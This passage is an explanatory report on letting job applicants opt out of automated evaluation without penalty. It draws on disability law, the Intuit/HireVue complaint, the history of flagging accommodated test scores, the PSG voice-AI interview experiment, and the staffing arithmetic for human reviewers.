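> Any applicant may choose to have a person evaluate their application instead of our software. We will protect that choice whether or not the law requires us to offer it. We will not reject, delay, rank lower or otherwise disadvantage applicants because they opted out or have no automated score, and we will not replace a missing score with zero, an estimate or any other value. If an applicant opts out, a person with the authority to advance their application will read it before we fill the interview places for that job. We will not show interviewers which applicants opted out, or use that information in any later decision about the applicant. We will use it only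 to run the opt-out and to check that it is fair. After each hiring round we will compare the interview rates and waiting times of people who opted out with those of other applicants. If people who opted out did worse, we will investigate, and we must show that the opt-out was not the cause. Applicants can complain to a named person outside the hiring team, who can see the full history of the file and reopen the decision. We will not penalize anyone for complaining.

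Part 1 protects people who use a voluntary opt-out, whom California's ban probably does not cover. Part 2 prohibits openly rejecting people for refusing, and its last few words remove the defence that the system treats all blanks alike. Part 3 stops recruiters from leaving refusers' files until the places are filled, and it rules out a reader who can only recommend rejection. Part 4 prevents the software from deciding the case through a default value.

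Part 5 protects applicants from having a refusal held against them at the interview or in later applications, but lets the employer use its records for the comparison in part 6. That comparison reveals harm that no single refuser could detect, and the employer has to explain any gap because it holds the evidence. With only 60 refusers, a small gap may well be chance, so the clause calls for an investigation rather than treating every difference as a breach. Part 7 gives applicants a remedy while the job may still be open, so they don't have to wait for a regulator.

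## Making alternatives equal for disabled people: what accessibility law requires

Employers can choose whether to adopt a no-penalty clause, but the law already gives disabled applicants much of what such a clause would provide. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 entitles them to a different assessment if the usual one would misjudge them, and to equal consideration afterwards. Disability law also provides the closest precedent for an alternative that does not show on a person's record. For decades, American testing organisations added a mark to the scores of people who had taken admissions tests with extra time, a practice known as flagging. Lawsuits led the main organisations to stop between 2000 and 2014, although researchers had not settled whether the flagged scores meant the same as the others.

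### What employers owe under the ADA

The ADA's employment rules apply to employers with at least 15 employees. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces them, explained how they apply to hiring software in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022).

The employer's main duty is to provide a reasonable accommodation. To request one, applicants only have to tell the employer that a medical condition may make a test difficult or lower their result. They don't need to say "reasonable accommodation" or mention the Act. Telling the software vendor counts too, and the employer is probably responsible if the vendor ignores the request. If the disability isn't obvious, the employer may ask for medical documents. Once these show that the disability could make the test harder or the result less accurate, the employer must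 provide another format or a more accurate assessment, unless this would involve significant difficulty or expense. For example, an applicant with limited use of their hands might answer a timed knowledge test aloud instead of typing. If no version of the test would work, the employer has to consider a different test of the same knowledge.

The Act also requires employers to choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skill in question and not impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer requires a score of 90% on a set of video games that measure memory. A blind applicant with an excellent memory fails because they can't see the screen.

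The same applicant has been "screened out", meaning that a disability lowered their result and they lost a job opportunity because of it. Screening someone out is unlawful if they could do the essential parts of the job, with an accommodation if they need one. An employer defending the test must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem. The rule also applies to simple filters. A chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment may screen out a person who stopped work for medical treatment. Jeff Sepeta, who feared that software would penalize his short contracts, could use this rule only if a disability had caused them.

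A tool that works for most people may still fail a particular disabled applicant, and a bias audit of the kind New York City requires does not rule this out. Auditors can compare average scores for men and women, but disabilities vary too much for one average to be informative, and employers usually don't know who is disabled. The law therefore depends heavily on individuals asking for changes, and they can ask only if they know what the software measures. The EEOC describes an employee who uses voice recognition instead of a keyboard and gets a poor productivity rating because the software counts keystrokes. If the employer had disclosed this, the employee could have asked for a different measure.

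Employers may not ask about disabilities or require medical examinations until they have made a conditional job offer. An employer that uses software before then that could identify an applicant's medical conditions breaks this rule even if the applicant has none, so the rule also protects people without disabilities. Employers may still ask whether applicants need an accommodation for the hiring process, but they must keep any medical information they receive confidential and store it apart from personnel files.

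The ADA bans retaliation against people who assert their rights under it, and it also bans coercion and interference. Courts have generally protected people who asked for an accommodation in good faith, even if they were not entitled to one. California's protection for people who opt out of automated decisions is narrower because it covers only those who have a right to opt out.

Disabled people may also decline an accommodation. An employer therefore shouldn't send every disabled applicant to the human route, even to help them. A blind applicant may prefer to take the scored test with a screen reader and be ranked with everyone else. But if an applicant can't do the essential parts of the job without the accommodation they declined, the employer can reject them.

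The EEOC removed the document from its website in January 2025, shortly after the change of administration, though copies remain on other sites. The document never had the force of law, so removing it did not change the Act or the regulations it explained. Employers and applicants can still use it as a guide to those rules, but they can't assume it reflects the agency's current priorities.

### The British duty to make adjustments

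The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, applies to employers of any size. If an employer's practice puts a disabled applicant at a substantial disadvantage, the employer must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage and can't charge the applicant for them. A disadvantage is substantial if it is more than minor or trivial. The Act restricts health questions before a job offer, but lets employers ask whether an applicant needs adjustments to an assessment.

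An employer owes this duty to an applicant only if it knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, about the disability and the likely disadvantage. Applicants who keep a disability private may therefore have no claim. Service providers and public bodies, by contrast, must anticipate what disabled people will need without waiting for a request.

A 2017 ruling by the Employment Appeal Tribunal shows how the duty applies to standardized tests. Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied for a trainee post with the Government Legal Service and had to take an online multiple-choice test of her judgement. The employer refused her request to write short answers instead, and she narrowly failed. The original tribunal accepted that the employer needed to test decision-making but found that it could have done so another way. The appeal tribunal upheld the original finding of discrimination.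 A person would probably have had to mark Brookes's written answers, so in practice she was asking for a human route. She won £860 in compensation, which gives employers only a small financial incentive to build such a route.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other legal groups filed a complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of D.K., a Deaf and Indigenous woman. Her employer, the financial software company Intuit, had interviewed her through a video platform made by HireVue. Public Justice (2025), one of the groups that filed the complaint, said she had been denied a promotion because of her disability and race.

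New England Biz Law Update (2025) gives the main allegations. D.K. asked for captions produced by a person. Intuit refused, telling her that HireVue's software included subtitles, but she found none when the interview began. She had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions, which can be incomplete and inaccurate. After rejecting her, Intuit sent feedback advising her to "practice active listening" and to give more concise and direct answers. She believes this feedback was generated automatically. The complaint also alleges that the platform could not accurately transcribe her speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025).

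Both companies rejected the complaint. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment in this interview. If HireVue is right, the claim that its AI misjudged D.K.'s speech is much weaker, but the claim about captions is unaffected, because an employer has to make an interview accessible whether people or software assess it. The agencies' investigations are largely confidential, and no public ruling has resolved the dispute.

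An opt-out from AI scoring might not have helped D.K. If a recruiter had assessed the same uncaptioned interview, she would still have struggled to follow the questions. In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she also criticizes the people who interpreted the results for not understanding how Deaf people communicate. Human assessment has to be accessible too, and assessors need to understand how the candidates communicate.

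### Flagging and the lawsuits that ended it

Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, took the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT) with extra time and a special computer. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, put the words "Scores obtained under special conditions" on score reports like his, according to Quimbee's *Breimhorst v. Educational Testing Services*. The business schools he applied to rejected him, and he sued ETS in July 1999, as Education Week's *Special Education* (2002) reported. The International Dyslexia Association and Californians for Disability Rights joined the case.

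Breimhorst and the two groups objected only to the mark, not to the accommodations. They argued that it was discriminatory and discouraged people from asking for changes they needed. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Breimhorst v. Educational Testing Service* shows that in March 2000 the judge dismissed one of their ADA claims but let another proceed under the section on examinations. That section's regulations require an exam to measure a disabled person's ability and not their impairment. ETS therefore had little reason to warn anyone about the scores if its accommodated tests measured ability properly, and it might have been breaking the law if they did not. The judge called the mark a "scarlet letter", according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Disability Rights Advocates' *Breimhorst v. ETS* (2002).

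ETS settled in December 2000. It agreed to stop flagging extended time on the GMAT and other tests it controlled, and to have a panel of experts consider whether to do the same for the SAT, the college entrance exam owned by the College Board. The panel had a non-voting chair and six members, including two specialists in test measurement. It voted four to two to end flagging.

The College Board then agreed to stop flagging scores for extended time, starting on 1 October 2003. The agreement, reproduced in Disability Rights Advocates' *Settlement Agreement and Full and Final Release of Claims* (2012), also covered reports issued after that date for tests taken earlier. The College Board admitted no liability. The agreement left open whether a testing organisation could flag a score if an accommodation changed what the test measured.

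#### The law school test

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, kept flagging accommodated scores for another decade. According to Blueprint Prep's *What California’s Ruling on Accommodated LSATs Means*, LSAC's notice told schools to interpret these scores "with great sensitivity and flexibility", and its reports left out the percentile rank that other applicants received. The missing rank alone would have shown that an applicant had received accommodations.

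California's civil rights agency sued LSAC in 2012, and the US Justice Department joined the case later that year. They objected to flagging and alleged that LSAC made accommodations too hard to get. LSAC denied the allegations. According to Lawdragon's *LSAT Provider Settles Disability Case with U.S*, LSAC replied that the Justice Department had known about the flags since at least 1986 and had helped word LSAC's notice to test-takers. No regulation explicitly banned flagging, although California passed a law against it in 2012.

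The 2014 *Consent Decree* permanently ended flagging for extended time and required LSAC to report the same information for every candidate. It also made accommodations easier to obtain. Candidates who had already received extra time on another admissions test generally needed only to prove it and tick a box confirming they still had the same difficulties. LSAC paid $7.73 million in penalties and damages, and the Justice Department's *Law School Admission Council Agrees to Systemic Reforms and $7.73 Million Payment* said the money would compensate more than 6,000 people. None of it was for past flagging, and LSAC admitted no wrongdoing.

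### Did flagged scores mean the same thing?

Flagging scores earned with extra time would have been easier to defend if the extra time had inflated them. In *The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities*, Gregg, Mather and colleagues (2002), the four SAT panel members who voted to end flagging, relied partly on two studies of how much scores rose with extra time. SAT sections are scored from 200 to 800.

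| Students | Change in conditions | Verbal gain | Math gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With disabilities | Standard time, then a retake with extra time | 45 | 38 |
| Without disabilities | Standard time on both attempts | 13 | 12 |
| Without disabilities | Estimated effect of extra time | 5 to 10 | 20 |

Gregg and colleagues concluded that extra time helped disabled students far more than nondisabled students and so gave a truer picture of disabled students' ability. Miriam Kurtzig Freedman, a lawyer specializing in testing and disability, challenged this conclusion in Education Next's *Disabling the SAT*. She pointed out that the disabled students had chosen to retake the test with extra time, so they might not represent disabled students in general. No study had given extra time to both groups and compared them directly. The students in the estimate also had not known they would get more time,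 and might have gained more if they could have planned for it.

It is better to check how well the scores predict grades, because colleges use SAT scores to judge how students will do. Scores earned with extra time overpredict if students later get lower grades than the scores predicted. On a standardized scale, the scores of male students with learning disabilities overpredicted their first-year college grades by 0.21, and those of female students with learning disabilities by only 0.02. The figure for Black men was 0.22, but nobody flagged their scores. Freedman replied that a flag describes the conditions of the test, not the group taking it. She was right that the conditions differed, but the figures still weaken the argument that an overprediction of that size justifies a warning.

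Colleges also look at school grades, and adding them changes the results. Laitusis, Mandinach and Camara (2002), in *Predictive Validity of SAT I Reasoning Test for Test-Takers with Learning Disabilities*, found that SAT scores and school grades together did not overpredict how men did in college, and that women did better than predicted. The sample was fairly small.

Extra time seems to reduce the predictive accuracy of test scores more than other accommodations do. The law professor Derek Muller reports in TaxProf Blog's *Muller: Time Accommodations and the Predictive Value of LSAT Scores* that people who take the LSAT with extra time score four to five points higher than those without accommodations, but that those scores overpredict their performance in law school. Most other accommodations, such as large print, produce scores that predict about as accurately as anyone else's.

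These results could mean that extra time raises some scores above a person's real ability, or that students do worse later because they no longer have the time they need. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following students who had extra time both on the admissions test and in their courses. Gregg and colleagues noted that nobody had done such a study of the SAT.

A later study of medical students, from 2015, had the same gap. It compared 449 students who had extra time on the medical school admissions test with 76,262 who did not. Those with extra time were less likely to pass their licensing exams and to graduate. But Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* that the researchers did not know who had extra time on the licensing exams. They cite a survey of medical schools in which the licensing body had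 refused accommodations to more than half of the students who applied after receiving them at school. Over a third of those it refused went on to fail.

The evidence doesn't establish that scores with and without extra time are equivalent. Of the two measurement specialists on the SAT panel, one answered "no" when considering whether the scores were comparable, and the other answered "not sure". Professional standards at the time called for a flag unless credible evidence showed that scores were comparable. The majority in effect reversed that burden by wanting proof of a substantial difference before flagging scores. The specialist who was unsure voted with the majority. Their choice is easier to defend as a decision about who should bear the uncertainty than as a finding about the scores, since a flag put all of the uncertainty on disabled students.

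It is also uncertain how much flags hurt people's chances of admission. Gregg and colleagues cite findings that colleges admitted too few students with learning disabilities and flagged scores. An older LSAC report, *Test Takers with Disabilities*, found that law schools admitted applicants with flagged scores at the rate their scores and grades predicted. Neither comparison would show harm to people who didn't ask for extra time because they wanted to avoid the flag.

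### What happened when the flags disappeared

Many admissions officers expected a rush of false claims. Press accounts cited by Freedman reported 79% opposition to the change. About 2% of the two million students taking the SAT each year already had accommodations, four times the share in 1987.

Samuel Abrams reports in Education Next's *Unflagged SATs* that the number of SAT takers with accommodations fell in 2004, the first year of unflagged scores, because the College Board had tightened its criteria. The average scores of students with accommodations rose by eight points in verbal and seven in math, while those of other students did not rise. In Washington, DC, students with accommodations scored more than 100 points above the others in each section. Abrams suspected that stricter rules favoured families who could afford advice and a diagnosis, but acknowledged that he had no conclusive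 evidence.

Approvals of LSAT accommodations, by contrast, rose from 729 in the 2012–13 testing year to 3,000 in 2016–17, according to LSAC's *Accommodated Test-Taker Trends and Performance*. Flagging ended during that period, but the consent decree also reduced the paperwork, so the increase doesn't measure how many people the flag had deterred. By 2022–23, according to Muller, LSAC was granting around 15,000 requests for extra time a year.

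### What carries over to other refusers

The strongest lesson for an opt-out is that an organisation should not penalise individuals for its own doubts about an alternative. If an employer is unsure whether its human evaluation is as reliable as its software, it can investigate and improve that evaluation, neither of which is achieved by putting a warning on the file of each person who opts out.

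The history of flagging does not show that an unmarked human route will be equivalent to an automated one. Students with extra time answered the same kinds of questions and were scored on the same scale, whereas a recruiter reading a CV makes a different kind of assessment. Freedman's argument that a changed test deserves a label is therefore stronger when applied to people who refuse automated evaluation than it was for students. But an employer controls both routes, so it can compare them without telling interviewers which one each candidate took. Colleges received scores from an outside organisation and could not check how it had produced them.

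Removing the mark is also harder when people opt out. LSAC could put the same information in every report because every candidate had a score. If an employer deletes the words "opted out", there is still a blank where the score should be, much like the missing percentile rank. The employer has to change what evaluators see as well as the label.

Freedman suggested letting every student choose extra time and flagging those who did. The flag would no longer reveal a disability, but colleges could still see that a student had chosen extra time and hold it against them. Recruiters could likewise penalize applicants for using an opt-out that is open to everyone if they can see who used it.

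Refusers without a disability generally have no legal right to these changes, and the ADA's ban on retaliation does not cover a refusal unrelated to disability. A fair human evaluation can use the same criteria and format for most refusers, but a disabled refuser may also need the format changed.

Testing organisations require proof of disability for extra time because nearly every student would like it, and wealthier families can get that proof more easily. An opt-out that requires no reason avoids this problem. If human evaluation offers no advantage over automated evaluation, an employer has no reason to demand proof. If human evaluation is easier, well-informed applicants will choose it for that reason, and the employer should remove that advantage before it starts checking applicants' motives.

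### The risk of revealing a disability

To get an accommodation, people usually have to disclose information they might prefer to keep private. Flagging scores earned with extra time exposed that information to more people, who could infer a disability because most students who received extra time had learning disabilities. Dorf on Law's *The LSAC's Contempt for LSAT Takers with Disabilities* (2018) describes the LSAT flag as involuntary "outing". Removing the flag kept the information from law schools, but candidates still had to tell LSAC. Weiner and colleagues cite research showing that students with anxiety, depression and chronic illnesses often go without accommodations because they fear stigma or damage to their careers.

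An employer that offers a human route only as an accommodation creates the same problem, because anyone who learns that an applicant used it can infer that the applicant probably has a disability. A route open to everyone reveals less. Suppose that 100 of the employer's 1,000 applicants are disabled, and that 60 applicants opt out, 30 of them disabled. An applicant who opted out would then have a 50% chance of being disabled, compared with about 7% for one who did not. Opting out still reveals something, so disabled applicants have a particular interest in keeping it from interviewers.

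Applicants who opt out without giving a reason may still have to disclose a disability later. A deaf applicant, for example, may find that the human route begins with a phone call and have to disclose their deafness then, perhaps to the recruiter who is about to assess them. A better opt-out notice would describe the format of the human route, so that applicants can see whether they would need further changes.

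Employers can reduce the need for disclosure by changing the process for everyone. Captions on every recorded question would have met at least part of D.K.'s need before she asked. Weiner and colleagues propose giving all medical exam candidates the longest time now available as an accommodation, typically double the standard time, while keeping limits on practical tests in which speed matters. An employer could remove the timer from a game meant to measure memory. Such changes take more staff or testing time, but nobody has to prove a disability to benefit, and the results don't show who needed the change.

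Some people will still need individual accommodations. Their requests should go to someone outside the hiring team, who can keep the diagnosis and medical documents confidential and give the recruiter only a practical instruction, such as "send the questions in large print". Other accommodations can't stay private, since an interviewer will notice a sign language interpreter. The employer then has to make sure the interviewer knows how to work with the interpreter and judges the applicant's answers by the same criteria as everyone else's.

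## Estimating how many will refuse and staffing the human route

An employer that opens a human route to everyone has to decide how many people will run it before knowing how many applicants will use it. If it assigns too few, files pile up and refusers may lose interview places to applicants who are no better. Opinion polls and actual behaviour suggest very different numbers. In a 2026 poll, 64% of Britons objected to employers filtering applicants with AI, but in a large experiment the year before, only 22% of applicants chose a human interviewer over an AI one.

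### What applicants chose in the Philippines

The experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) covers the 70,884 applications the company received for 48 job postings between 7 March and 7 June 2025. The jobs were entry-level and paid about $280 to $435 a month. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. Recruiters interviewed the first group, an AI voice agent interviewed the second by phone, and applicants in the third chose between the two.

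The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, covering up to 14 topics such as work experience, shift patterns and career goals. At the start of the call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to offer the job, without any score from the AI.

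| | Recruiter interviewed | AI interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.6% | 5.4% |

All three differences are too large to be due to chance. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired through AI interviews were no less productive. The AI may have done better because it was more thorough. Its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters, partly because recruiters ended more interviews early.

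In the group with a choice, 13,079 applicants picked an interviewer, and 78% of them picked the AI. The share was 82% among people who applied online and 69% among those who walked into one of the company's recruitment centres.

Among applicants who had no choice, about 5% of the AI interviews with a transcript ended because the applicant was unwilling to keep talking to an AI. Another 7% failed for technical reasons. The 5% figure measures refusal only among people who took the call.

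Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the tests than those who chose a recruiter. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 in English, compared with 3.37, and 47.5 out of 100 in analytical skills, compared with 49.8. Only about a quarter of the people who made a choice have test scores, because many never reached the tests, so the gap may not hold for everyone. But an employer has no reason from these scores to expect that people who ask for a human will be weaker applicants.

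An employer that scores CVs can't simply use the 22% as its forecast. These applicants were choosing whether a person or AI would interview them, and a person made every decision either way. Online applicants had also already passed an automated filter, which gave them points for things like valid contact details and replies to messages, and nobody could opt out of that. The experiment covers one company and one kind of job, which is mostly talking on the phone. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI recruitment research, warns that AI interviews can reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with job performance, which is a bigger risk in other occupations. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian himself cautions that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. After the study, he took an unpaid advisory post at PSG,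 which had supplied the data but played no part in the analysis.

### Why polls suggest a much higher number

On 30 July 2026 YouGov (2026) asked people in Great Britain whether it was acceptable for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles". According to TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*, 64% of the 4,926 adults who answered called it unacceptable. If everyone who disapproved also refused, the employer with 1,000 applicants would have to read 640 files instead of 220.

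An applicant may think AI interviews are bad for job seekers in general and still take one tonight if the alternative is waiting for a recruiter. In the PSG experiment, some applicants in the choice group also answered a survey about AI. Among those who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% still chose the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected it to help them. The comparison covers only 186 people, but they were applying to the same company and had the same choice, so differences between Britain and the Philippines can't explain the result. British attitudes were similarly split in a King's College London survey of 2,000 people in April 2026, where 48% said they would rather avoid AI, yet 43% expected to use it in future and only 26% did not.

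People also care about who makes the decision. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make the final hiring choice, but only 41% opposed using it to review applications (Tech Brew, 2023). Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,832 job seekers by Greenhouse, a company that sells recruitment software. They would accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules. PSG provided human review, so an employer whose software rejects people without it should expect more refusals than PSG had.

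When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans, 81% wanted a person and AI together, 14% wanted only a person and 3% wanted only AI. Medical scans are very different from job applications, but the answers suggest that some people who object to AI in a poll want to add a person and would not insist on removing the software. They may be content with the automated route if a recruiter actually reads the results.

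#### Waiting times

PSG's offer also favoured the AI. The web page where online applicants chose their interviewer described the AI interview as available at their convenience, while a human interview depended on when a recruiter was free. Chicago Booth lists convenience as a likely reason for the AI's popularity, along with a more standardized interview and a belief that it would be fairer.

Applicants got an interview sooner with the AI, but they did not start work sooner. Among online applicants who were eventually hired, the typical wait for a first interview was about a third of a day with the AI and half a day with a recruiter. Recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview and 2.6 days after conducting one themselves. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days for the AI group and 19 for the other, although that difference could be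 chance. An applicant who chose the AI to save time may have been interviewed a few hours sooner but waited several days longer for a decision. If the page had given the full waiting time for each option, more people might have chosen a recruiter.

#### Defaults

How many people refuse also depends on how the employer handles applicants who make no choice. At PSG, online applicants who made no choice received a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. At the recruitment centres, a recruiter asked instead, and 31% of applicants chose a human interviewer, compared with 18% online. The researchers didn't randomize who asked, and people who turn up in person may already prefer talking to a person, so the way the offer was made may not explain the whole gap.

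PSG followed up until fewer than 3% of applicants had made no choice. Most employers will not do this, so the default will matter much more for them. Suppose that 220 of the 1,000 applicants ask for a recruiter, 480 ask for the software and 300 skip the question. If the employer offers an opt-out, the 300 who skipped go to the software and recruiters read 220 files. If the employer needs consent to use the software, those 300 go to the recruiters, who then read 520 files, more than twice as many, even though the applicants made the same choices.

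#### Visibility

Every applicant in PSG's choice group received the offer directly, but the Cornell students who searched employers' websites for New York's notices mostly found nothing. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, about one participant in eight was unsure whether AI had ever evaluated them for a job.

An employer can roughly forecast how many applicants will refuse automated evaluation by multiplying the number of applicants by the share who will notice the offer and the share of those who will accept it. If all of 1,000 applicants notice the offer and 22% choose a recruiter, 220 will refuse. If the offer is in a linked privacy policy that three in ten applicants read, about 66 will. An employer that receives only 60 requests may therefore have few applicants who object to its software, or it may have made the offer hard to find. It can find out which by asking a sample of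 applicants afterwards whether they knew they had a choice.

### How many hours the human route takes

The reading time is the number of files multiplied by the minutes per file. The table assumes ten minutes per file, enough to read a whole application, compare it with the job's criteria and write a short reason for the decision. It also assumes that one reader can do this for four hours a day over ten working days, which comes to 240 files.

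| What the employer assumes | Files | Reading time | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people notice the offer (6%) | 60 | 10 hours | 1 |
| Applicants behave as PSG's did (22%) | 220 | 37 hours | 1 |
| Half choose a recruiter | 500 | 83 hours | 3 |
| Everyone who disapproves also refuses (64%) | 640 | 107 hours | 3 |

Ten working days for reading fits the notice drafted earlier for this employer. Scoring starts on 22 March and replies go out by 9 April, which gives 15 weekdays. If reading takes ten, five remain for combining the results, checking them and writing to applicants.

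With 220 refusers, one reader is barely enough. A single sick day cuts the number of files the reader can finish to 216, leaving four unread, so the employer needs a trained substitute. Ten minutes per file is also an assumption, which the employer should test by timing readers on last year's applications. At 15 minutes per file, 220 files would take 55 hours and require a second reader.

The 50% row has a precedent in the PSG experiment, where about half of the applicants at the recruitment centres chose a human interviewer in the first week. By the seventh week, that share had fallen to 22%. Online, the weekly share stayed between 15% and 25%. An employer introducing an opt-out may therefore see more refusals at first, while the software is unfamiliar.

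The employer can improve its forecast while applications are still coming in. If 44 of the first 200 applicants choose a recruiter, the rate for the whole round is probably between 16% and 28%, which would require 27 to 47 hours of reading. The employer then has a couple of weeks to find a second reader. Early applicants may differ from late ones, so it should check the rate again halfway through.

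If people opt out at the interview stage, each case takes longer. PSG's full-length interviews lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so interviewing 220 people would take between 37 and 73 hours, not counting the time to evaluate their answers. The extra cost is still modest. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview cost $2.48 with a recruiter in a low-wage country and $1.30 with an AI, so giving 220 people a human interviewer would add about $260. In a high-wage country, where they estimate that a recruiter cost $6.37 per interview, it would add about $1,100. These figures are deliberately cautious estimates, not the company's accounts, and they exclude a $10,000 charge for setting up the AI.

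### When the places run out before the files do

Having too few human readers does more harm than it would if everyone waited equally, because only the refusers wait. If the employer fills places as it goes, a growing queue can deprive them of most of the interviews they would otherwise have had.

Suppose the employer takes applications over 20 working days and offers interviews on a rolling basis. Fifty people apply each day, and 11 of them choose review by a recruiter. On both routes, 15% of applicants are good enough to interview, so 150 people qualify for 100 interview places, and each place goes to the next person who passes. The employer planned for 60 refusers, so it set aside half an hour of recruiter time a day, enough for three files. The table compares that plan with two better-staffed ones.

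| Reading time per day | Files read per day | Wait for someone who applies on day 10 | Places that go to refusers | Refusers' selection rate | Everyone else's selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 minutes | 11 | None | 22 | 10% | 10% |
| 80 minutes | 8 | About 4 days | 17 | 8% | 11% |
| 30 minutes | 3 | About 27 days | 7 | 3% | 12% |

If the reader spends half an hour a day on refusers' files, the backlog grows by eight files a day. By day 10 there are 80 files waiting, and a refuser who applies then won't have their file read until about day 37. The places run out on day 16. By then about 127 refusers have applied without anyone opening their files, and 45 more have yet to apply. The reader may have judged every file fairly, and nobody held a refusal against anyone, but applicants on the automated route were still almost four times as likely to get an interview.

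Matching the reader's hours to the average workload isn't quite enough either, because applications don't arrive evenly. A busy Monday creates a backlog, while on a quiet Tuesday the reader may run out of files and can't save the spare time for later. Queueing theory has a simple formula for this when there is one reader, arrivals are random and some files take much longer than others. The average time to get through the queue and be read is the reading time divided by the share of the reader's time that is spare. For an employer that receives 110 minutes of reading a day:

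- A reader with 116 minutes a day has about 5% to spare. The average is 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200 minutes of reading time, which takes nearly two days.
- A reader with 138 minutes a day has about 20% to spare. The average is 10 ÷ 0.20, or 50 minutes, which takes less than half a day.

The second reader works only 22 minutes a day longer.

The safest solution is to stop filling interview places in order of arrival. The employer can wait until applications close and evaluate everyone before choosing whom to interview, as the notice promises. One late evaluation then delays the whole round, which gives managers a reason to find another reader.

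An employer that has to hire on a rolling basis can hold back the automated results instead. If the reader is still working through the refusers who applied on day 8, the employer doesn't open the software's results for day 9 until the reader has finished. Both groups then wait equally long, and places still go to people in the order they applied.

PSG had a steady supply of vacancies rather than a fixed number of places, so recruiters asked whether each applicant was good enough and did not have to choose among them. A slow human route therefore delays refusers but does not deprive them of a place. The delay still matters because PSG's applicants often applied to several recruitment companies at once and could take another job while they waited.

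### What the reader has to be able to do

Hiring enough readers achieves little if they don't read carefully. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that expect people to oversee an algorithm's results. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do so. He argued that these policies also cause harm, because they make faulty tools look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for mistakes onto junior staff.

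Green wrote about officials who decide whether to accept an algorithm's output. His evidence does not apply directly to a recruiter who reads a refuser's application without a score, because that recruiter has no output to accept or reject. It would apply if the recruiter could see a score. Green's point about blame applies either way, since a recruiter with 30 minutes to read 11 files will make mistakes that are the employer's fault.

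More recent studies suggest that people don't always defer to software. Jabarian and Henkel cite research in which people gave too little weight to AI predictions in radiology and fact-checking, and two studies in which judges often departed from an algorithm's recommendation. They also cite a 2024 paper by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, in which recruiters changed their assessments of applicants once they saw AI scores.

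PSG's recruiters also made decisions differently when AI conducted the interview, even though it gave them no scores. They rated each interview from 1 to 3. A rating one standard deviation higher raised the applicant's chance of an offer by about nine percentage points when a recruiter had conducted the interview, but by only about four when the AI had. Recruiters also relied more on the language test after AI interviews. Adjusting for differences between applicants, jobs and recruiters narrowed the gap to ten points versus seven. People may simply trust an interview less when they didn't conduct it themselves, so the AI may not be the cause.

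Reviewers sometimes give software too little weight, so training them to be more sceptical of it could make matters worse. It is easier to hide the score from them. A refuser shouldn't have a score, but one may remain from an earlier application or from before they changed their mind. The reviewer's screen should leave out any such score, along with other applicants' scores and coloured labels, which would tempt the reviewer to guess where the refuser would have ranked.

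A reader on the human route needs the authority to decide who gets an interview, just as the recruiter who reviewed an interview at PSG could decide that the applicant should get an offer. A reader who can only recommend an applicant has to persuade a manager who may be looking at a ranked list that omits the applicant.

The reader should judge applications by written criteria, with examples, that match what the software is meant to measure. PSG's recruiters considered customer service experience, spoken English, the risk that the applicant would soon leave, and salary expectations, and gave a short reason with each rating. Even so, some recruiters made offers much more often than others, perhaps partly because they worked in different places and filled different jobs. An employer with more than one reader should have them all judge the same 20 old applications before the round begins and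 discuss the ones they disagree about. It should then assign files at random or in strict rotation, as PSG did, so that nobody can steer refusers to the harshest reader.

A human interviewer also needs to cover every topic in the interview guide. PSG's recruiters had the same guide as the AI but covered less of it, and the people they interviewed received fewer offers. Applicants who choose a human interviewer shouldn't miss the chance to mention relevant experience because the interviewer was in a hurry.

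The employer should protect the reader's hours as it would an interview panel's. If recruiters read refusers' files after their other work, that reading will be the first task they postpone in a busy week. Four hours of reading a day is only an assumption, so the employer should check whether readers judge the last files of a session as carefully as the first.

People who opt out should hear back on the same date as everyone else, and one named manager should be responsible for meeting that deadline. The manager should see each day how many files are waiting and how long the oldest has been waiting, and should be able to bring in another reader. If no one is available, the manager should postpone the decision for both the automated and human routes so that the reader doesn't have to skim the last 50 files or leave them unread.

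## Preventing a refusal from being read as bad news

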